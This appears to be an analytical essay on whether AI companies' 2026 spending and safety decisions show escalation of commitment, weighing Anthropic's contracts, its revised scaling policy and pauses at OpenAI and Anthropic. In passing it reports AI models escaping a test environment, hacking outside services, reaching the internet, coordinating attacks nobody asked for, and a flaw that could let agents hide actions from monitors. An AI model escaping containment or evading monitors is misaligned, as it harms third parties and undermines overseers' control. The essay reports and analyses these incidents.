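### How much of the money is sunk

Anthropic's commitments fall into four classes. The first is money it has spent and can't recover, such as payments for computing it has already used. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it spent at least another $5.0 billion in the third quarter on capacity rented at short notice. The total since the start of 2025 is at least $21.2 billion.

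Some of this was a running cost, like the solvent factory's electricity. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Revenue also paid for much of the compute. By June 30, 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had spent only $9.4 billion more than it took in from customers.

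The second class is money spent on things the company could sell or use for other work. Little of Anthropic's spending falls in this class, because it mostly rents. Nearly all the data centers of the four larger firms do, since chips that Google meant for its own models can also run a cloud customer's software. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google has more demand for its data centers than it can satisfy. In UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA warns that Google's specialized chips would be harder than Nvidia's to lease to someone else, because fewer customers can use them. Any chip also loses value as better ones appear.

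The $900.9 billion is in the third class, money under contract, and some of the contracts cost much more to leave than others. Anthropic must pay at least $276.2 billion of it to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). However, Anthropic pays that money only as the three companies deliver the capacity.

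Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is much easier to leave. It costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In December 2026 the contract has 30 months and $37.5 billion left, but Anthropic could leave by paying for three months, or $3.75 billion. Counting the whole contract therefore overstates the binding commitment tenfold. Anthropic's later deals with SpaceX may have stricter terms.

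Some leases divide the loss among several parties. In a $63 billion deal, lenders are financing a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the amount outstanding, Broadcom will pay the difference. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion, bringing the lenders' total to $29 billion. Anthropic might still be liable for the rest, but the deal shows that Broadcom thinks the equipment would have some value to others.

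The fourth class is spending that a company has only announced or expects. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) describes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements with no fixed amount. Anthropic leaves these payments out of its total.

| Class | Anthropic's money, in billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Spent and unrecoverable | at least 21.2 since January 2025 |
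| Spent, but resaleable or usable for other work | small, since it mostly rents |
| Under contract | 900.9 |
| Announced, with no fixed amount | 150–175 |

The capital commitment is therefore about $1.1 trillion, of which about 2 percent is sunk. The solvent firm's sunk cost was 60 percent of its commitment. Including the spending before 2025 and the rest of the third-quarter compute bill would raise the 2 percent somewhat, but it would stay well below 60 percent.

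Payments that Anthropic can't avoid, like sunk costs, should not affect its decisions. Suppose it owes $10 billion for a year's capacity whether or not it uses it, and running a new model on the chips would earn $4 billion after all other costs. On paper the model loses $6 billion, but leaving the chips idle loses $10 billion. An outsider might accuse the managers of spending more on a failing project when they were reducing the loss. Persistence under this kind of contract is therefore poor evidence of a sunk-cost effect.

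The contracts also leave Anthropic free to choose how it uses the chips. It treats its compute as one pool for training, research or serving customers, and customers have wanted more than it could supply. If it abandoned a new model as too dangerous, it could use the capacity to sell access to older ones, at least while customers still wanted them.

However, the contracts create a strong need for future income. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, Anthropic must pay an average of about $117 billion a year. Four times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is $68 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company told investors it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Most of its customers, however, can cut their use or leave at short notice. Managers in that position have a great deal to gain from believing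 that the next model is safe enough to sell. As in Bénabou's model, this motive comes from future value, so it would be just as strong if Anthropic had spent nothing so far.

### The conditions for escalation

The table compares two kinds of company against six conditions that researchers have linked to escalation. Judging whether OpenAI meets the last condition would require knowing the terms of its contracts.

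| Condition | Anthropic | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original decision makers are still in charge | Holds | Holds |
| The bad news is ambiguous | Holds for the hazard, largely fails for the business | Holds for both |
| The goal is close | Unknown | Unknown |
| The commitment is public | Holds, but in two directions | Holds weakly |
| Competitors continue | Holds | Holds |
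| Exit is costly | Holds for the company, less so for a single model | Largely fails |

All seven of Anthropic's founders still lead it. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. An outside trust elects a majority of the board, though thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Most of OpenAI's founders have left, according to *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* on the Greek news site newmoney, but Sam Altman still runs the company. The chief executives of the four larger firms all took office before the surge in AI spending and approved it themselves.

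This condition is easy to establish but may not matter much, because Staw's responsibility effect has replicated poorly and much of the sunk-cost effect in the acquisitions Guenzel studied persisted after the responsible executive left. It would matter more if someone wanted to replace the decision makers at Anthropic, because the founders' votes would make that harder.

The bad news about the hazard is open to interpretation. In the first risk factor of its prospectus, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), Anthropic admits that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and have taken harmful actions that nobody directed. Nobody disputes that this happened, but people disagree about whether it points to a later disaster or to faults that engineers will fix. The same disagreement applies to the other companies, which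 build similar systems.

The same news can be good for a company commercially and bad for safety. According to Rijo, Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that it may "imminently" reach a point at which AI dramatically speeds up its research. That is a warning sign under the company's own safety policy, but thezvi interprets the filing to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The liver deaths at the solvent firm, by contrast, could not have been mistaken for a commercial success.

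Closeness to the goal is harder to assess. In Garland and Conlon's experiments, participants knew how much of the project remained. AI companies have no agreed point at which their work is complete, and only about half of Anthropic's contracted payments are due before the end of 2030. Managers may still feel that a breakthrough is near, and the completion effect probably depends on that feeling. Individual data centers do have completion dates, so the effect could make companies more likely to finish them, but finishing a building is very different from persisting with an unsafe model.

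Anthropic has made public commitments that can conflict. It has promised shareholders growth, and its legal purpose is the responsible development of AI for the benefit of humanity. A founder who wants to look consistent could cite either one to justify releasing a model or withholding it. The larger firms publish spending forecasts every quarter, but these bind them only loosely. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because suppliers delivered capacity late.

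Unlike the observers in Dorison's trust experiments, these firms' shareholders haven't always rewarded persistence. The four firms lost a combined $900 billion in market value the day after they reported their third-quarter results, according to Business Standard, which attributed the fall mainly to their AI spending. Alphabet's shares dropped 13 percent, but its search revenue had also slowed, so investors weren't reacting to the spending alone.

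Competitors are continuing to invest. EconoTimes reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said a company with too little capacity could lose its customers to others. The pressure resembles that of the dollar auction, except that the runner-up also gets something back, since Anthropic and OpenAI each sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI services a year. That could change if one company's AI began to improve itself much faster than everyone else's.

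Leaving the business would be expensive for Anthropic, though not immediately ruinous. On September 30 it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, and in November it raised roughly $105 billion more from its listing and a private share sale. Together these would cover the coming year's $70.7 billion more than three times. Amodei has said that the company bases its commitments on a growth forecast cautious enough that he expects to beat it about nine times out of ten. That protects the company against disappointing sales, but it isn't a rule for stopping if a model proves dangerous.

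The larger firms could leave more cheaply. Meta and Google would keep their advertising businesses, and all four would own data centers they could use or rent out. But if they all withdrew at once, that capacity would have far fewer customers.

### Where the comparison is weak

AI companies' sales are growing fast, so their investors are not clearly backing a failing venture. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Each dollar it spent on compute brought in $0.40 of revenue at the start of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year, and Amazon's rose by 39 percent.

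Some reported losses are less alarming than they look. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for Anthropic over nine months, but $94.3 billion of it is an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value. Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million would have been an operating profit of about $1.4 billion without a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations.

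An owner who ignored the money already spent might therefore choose to continue, as the solvent firm's owner would. The investment may still turn out badly, since Alphabet, Meta and Amazon all spent more cash in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. But investors can't yet tell a failing investment from one that hasn't had time to earn a return. For people who own no shares but would suffer from a catastrophe, withdrawal could be better even if AI is very profitable.

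The most serious harms from AI are also still only forecasts. The solvent manager had a study of people who had died, and participants in escalation experiments read about setbacks that had already happened. No AI system has escaped human control with catastrophic results, so nobody can check an executive's estimate against a count of victims. Under Festinger's theory, this uncertainty makes self-deception more likely than in the solvent case. It also makes self-deception much harder to demonstrate, because independent experts disagree and a low estimate may be honest.

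The comparison is weakest on what the founders believed at the start. In the usual account, managers invest first, learn of a danger later and then persuade themselves that it is small. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it would not develop AI safely, and only then raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build their own models. Five years later, their prospectus still warns of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, so the money has not led them to deny the danger in public, whatever its other effects.

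Under Festinger's theory, people should find it hard to take back a belief that they have repeated in public for years and built a company on, and much easier to add a justification, such as that a careful developer at the frontier is better than a careless one. Amodei has argued along these lines that Anthropic shows it is possible "to build carefully and succeed commercially". In September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down, and in November he took the company public. These actions are consistent if one company can't slow the race by itself, which is the filing's position as summarized by thezvi.

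An AI company's justification for staying in the field may be correct, but it depends on how much the company's participation changes the danger, which is even harder to check than the size of the danger. Suppose a founder thinks the chance of catastrophe is 12 percent if his company leaves the field to its rivals and 10 percent if it stays. On those estimates, he should stay. But if the company speeds up the race so much that staying raises the chance to 13 percent, he should leave. An error of three percentage points is enough to lead him to the wrong decision, even while he sincerely warns the public of a 10 percent chance of disaster. Someone looking for motivated reasoning at an AI company should therefore examine its estimate of its own effect on the danger as well as its estimate of the danger.

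Nothing shows that past spending has biased that estimate. The founders seem to have believed that a careful company could help before they had much spending to justify, and a belief that came before the investment can't have been caused by it. Better evidence of bias would be a change over time, such as the founders growing more confident in the company's good influence as its contracts grew, while former colleagues with the same information and no shares did not.

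The prospectus is weak evidence of anyone's private estimate of the danger, because it was written under competing pressures. Lawyers want a company to disclose every risk so that shareholders can't later claim it misled them, while the people selling the shares want it to sound like a normal business. thezvi complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot", whereas newmoney presents the same warning as a striking thing to tell investors.

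The founders' own share sales are also weak evidence of whether they fear a catastrophe. They sold about $2 billion of stock in the listing and kept a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. Keeping that much suggests they expect the company to do well, but someone who feared a catastrophe would also gain little by selling, because the cash would be no safer than the shares.

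## What AI companies did when hazards appeared

In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy, and both Anthropic and OpenAI halted some of their work to make it safer. These decisions are better evidence than a prospectus or a share sale because managers made them when they faced a hazard and caution meant giving something up. But a critic can find escalation in almost any decision after the fact, so this section states the predictions before examining the decisions. The table compares escalation with two rival explanations: competition, in which managers judge the danger correctly but expect rivals to carry on if they stop, and prudence, in which managers weigh the dangers and benefits fairly and act on the result.

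| | Escalation | Competition | Prudence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety thresholds | Loosen as the company's models approach them | Loosen if rivals won't accept the same limits | Move in either direction as the evidence changes |
| Scrutiny of evidence | Bad news has to pass a stricter test than good news | Equal in private, though rivals' plans affect what follows | Equal |
| Risk estimates | Fall below outsiders' estimates as spending rises | Don't depend on spending | Follow the evidence |
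| Limits on the whole industry | Unwelcome | Welcome | Welcome if they reduce the danger |

The last row is the most useful for distinguishing escalation from competition. A manager who can't bear to waste past spending should dislike a limit on the whole industry as much as one on his own company, since either would leave his company's computer chips idle. A manager who fears only his rivals should welcome an industry-wide limit and resist one that applies only to his company. But several motives can be present in the same company. Continuing also counts as escalation only if stopping has better prospects, which nobody has established for AI.

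### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, the company had to add stricter safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

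Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from a more ambitious list of measures it recommends for the whole industry. The company also promised to publish nonbinding safety goals, on which it will grade itself, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements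 alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that protecting a model from theft by the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic executives put more weight on rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

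The timing fits the first escalation prediction, since Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. Anthropic also treated ambiguous evidence differently depending on how hard the safeguards were to put in place. When test results were doubtful at an earlier level, where the safeguards were manageable, it added the safeguards anyway. It used the same kind of doubt as part of its case for dropping the pledge at the higher levels, where the safeguards might be impossible. Akerlof and Dickens's model predicts that people will deny a hazard more readily when the remedy is expensive. Anthropic instead admitted that it could no longer show the risk to be low, and changed what it would do about it.

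Competition explains more of the details. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone at the company says the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. If so, the exception for rivals dates from 2023, before most of the spending, so later spending can't have caused it.

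The exception doesn't settle whether the company behaved well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and even according to the post from inside the company, people could easily take the old policy as binding. Like the executives who ignored their own stopping rules in the 1997 study of failing products, Anthropic had written its own rule and was free to change it.

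Prudence can explain the change only if a pause by Anthropic alone would have done little good or would have let less careful developers take the lead. Anthropic's managers may well have believed this, but it is also the most convenient belief for them. The change therefore counts somewhat against prudence as a complete explanation. It is much weaker evidence about the influence of past spending, because spending more on training brings models closer to the thresholds, so spending and closeness to the thresholds would rise together whatever the motive.

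### OpenAI's pauses

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then had to deal with an incident that had directly affected other firms and that it could hardly have kept secret.

A second warning came from OpenAI itself, which announced on August 7 that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI kept its threshold as its model approached it. But it decided for itself when the safeguards were good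 enough, and it reached that decision by September 1, only 25 days after the announcement.

The table lists the main stoppages at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) give the August dates, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the September pause. The dates for Anthropic come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and pre-training is the earlier stage in which it learns from large amounts of data.

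| Company and period | What stopped | How long | What prompted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The July break-ins and internal tests of Astra |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | The same |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | A research model gained limited internet access |
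| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | No incident, according to the company |

Both of OpenAI's pauses have therefore ended, although it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of September.

OpenAI has not given a total cost. It wrote in August that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitored. *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of November 30, described the September pause as having "a real competitive cost". The company had a reason to stress these burdens, because it was asking for shared standards that would impose similar ones on its rivals.

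The September pause may also have cost OpenAI less than it seemed to. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity. If its training chips could also serve customers, a pause would have relieved the shortage.

Short pauses like these do little to distinguish the explanations, because nearly any company would pause briefly after its models had attacked other firms, if only to reassure customers and regulators. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that escalation, competition and prudence start out equally likely, and that the probability of a two-week pause after a public break-in is 80 percent under escalation, 85 percent under competition and 95 percent under prudence. The pause would then raise the probability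 of prudence only from 33 to 37 percent. A year-long halt that no incident had forced would be far more informative. If the corresponding probabilities were 10, 20 and 70 percent, it would raise the probability of prudence from 33 to 70 percent.

How OpenAI examined the evidence reveals more than how long it paused. In August it tested its research environments and introduced controls meant to prevent any single security failure from giving a model internet access. It restarted the large run on August 28. In September, a configuration error gave a research model limited access. During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defenses, and they found ways to escape from isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet.

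The August tests had evidently missed these weaknesses, so OpenAI may have accepted reassuring results too readily, which would fit the second escalation prediction. But OpenAI was still moving work to the new controls when it described them in August, and the weaknesses are easier to see in hindsight. After the second failure, it also searched harder for bad news and published some of what it found, which goes against the prediction.

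The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, found several further vulnerabilities during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Allowing the review would have been unwise for a company that wanted to protect a comfortable view of its own safety.

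The delay to Astra's release, which OpenAI announced in August, is better evidence against escalation than the pauses. Astra had played no part in the July break-ins, and the bad news about it came from OpenAI's own tests, which the public might never have heard about. However, the break-ins had happened only a month earlier and a second incident could have driven customers away, so self-interest would also have favored caution.

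### Anthropic's response to its rival's incident

Anthropic first responded publicly to OpenAI's August pause by saying that its own guardrails prevented the kinds of behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

On September 12, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it. Of everything these companies did in 2026, the August statement comes closest to the bias that escalation of commitment predicts, because it treated bad news as a rival's problem. But it may have been only a company's usual defense of its product, and Amodei, the company's chief executive, contradicted it within a month.

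The delay that Amodei announced on November 30 is harder to reconcile with escalation. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, and he wrote that neither a safety incident nor a credible fear of one prompted the decision. The company had also put off full internal use of one advanced model and paused the general release of new ones. It had already signed its huge computing contracts and had just sold shares to the public, so reluctance to slow down should have been strongest then.

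Anthropic used the delay in pretraining its next model to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that dozens of technical employees had moved to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run models, and that more than 100 others were following. Moving the people who build the next model is more disruptive than changing a date, and managers who expected to resume at full speed in January would have been less willing to move them.

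Still, smaller research projects continued, and outsiders can't check whether the model would have been ready for pre-training in November. Anthropic was also under some outside pressure, since METR had published findings earlier that month that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day, but Amodei's essay contained other news that could have moved the price.

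Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. That decision will be more informative than the first six weeks of the delay. Neither escalation nor competition would easily explain a long extension while OpenAI keeps training. Starting on schedule would show little unless outsiders could see what standard the company had applied.

The company also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the state of the art. During that time, it won't use the model in research on making later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors. Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

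Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day waiting period for each generation of models hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that dangerous capabilities are six generations away once self-improvement takes off. Anthropic's waiting periods would then add at most 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the legislation Amodei proposes. Their true delay would be shorter, because older models could keep helping with research. Anthropic adopted a waiting period about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it thinks everyone should accept, which is roughly what one would expect from a company that takes the danger seriously but is unwilling to fall far behind its rivals.

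### The public exchange on pacing

Amodei's September essay argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in OpenAI's incident, a group of agents had acted together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He stressed that slowing down didn't mean halting training. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

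*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported OpenAI's calls for restraint three days before the essay appeared. Siddiqui describes a staff meeting at which Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies. Altman agreed with Amodei on the day of the essay and promised to admit independent evaluators too. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also supported a slower pace, while the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives.

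Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave more qualified support. According to The Indian Express, he backed independent auditors but also wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster, and he warned against letting a handful of organizations control the field. His worry about concentrated power may be sincere, but his position would also suit Microsoft, which rents out computing capacity and gains when more companies use AI.

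The heads of the two leading companies asked for a limit on everyone, which managers protecting past spending should have resisted. This favors competition over escalation as an explanation, though a leading company can gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his appeal. That kind of self-interest doesn't explain why Musk agreed, since his company was behind.

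A company also risks little by calling for a limit that governments are unlikely to impose. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown and that the Chinese response was hostile. Admitting evaluators is a better test of sincerity because a company can do it alone and the evaluators may find something embarrassing, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR in October. OpenAI has also begun publishing a measure of its models' progress that it considers commercially sensitive, hoping the industry will adopt it as a basis for shared limits.

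The two chief executives disagreed about how much a company can do by itself. Amodei thought some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Altman replied that companies didn't have to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to start reassuring the public. If he is right, competition is a weaker excuse for the companies' behavior than they have suggested.

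### Amodei's view of the danger during 2026

Under escalation, executives' estimates of the risk should fall as their companies spend more. Amodei's public statements went the other way.

- In January, according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), he thought that governments, companies and the public were greatly underestimating what could go wrong. But Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read his essay of that month as a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead regardless.
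- In June, in Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to a wise but very slow tree that has to defend its forest from an army.
- In September he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and that companies had to slow down.
- In November he wrote that AI might soon be able to build its successors without human help.

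These are warnings rather than probabilities, and he made them in a year of alarming incidents. An honest observer's estimate of the risk would have risen too, possibly by more. Comparing AI researchers in companies with those in universities wouldn't settle whether a financial stake biases such judgments, because the comparison would have the same selection problem as the surveys of toxicologists. Amodei's case can't isolate the effect of money either, because the value of his stake, his knowledge and the models' abilities all grew during the same months.

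His view of what one company can do changed more than his view of the danger. Early in 2026 he suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation, as Semafor reported when Anthropic dropped its pledge. In November Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for a law. Perhaps he had overestimated the pressure from rivals, or perhaps Anthropic had moved far enough ahead by then to delay. Either could be true even if past spending didn't affect his judgment.

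Amodei's belief that Anthropic makes the world safer has been much more stable. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company lowers overall risk because its careful practices pressure other companies to copy them. He says, for example, that when job candidates tell a rival they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, the rival often becomes more interested in that practice. He concedes that this influence is stronger when Anthropic leads the field and that leading also speeds up the race, but concludes that the company's record supports its strategy.

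Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its own safety standards are far too low. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei admits that a company can influence others without being the leader. If so, Anthropic doesn't need to lead for its example to have benefits, which weakens its case for building the most capable models.

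Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This rule depends on the judgment of the people who would have to stop, and it doesn't specify what evidence would change their minds. Anthropic's managers could follow it sincerely and still never stop, because any bias in their beliefs would also affect their judgment of whether to stop.
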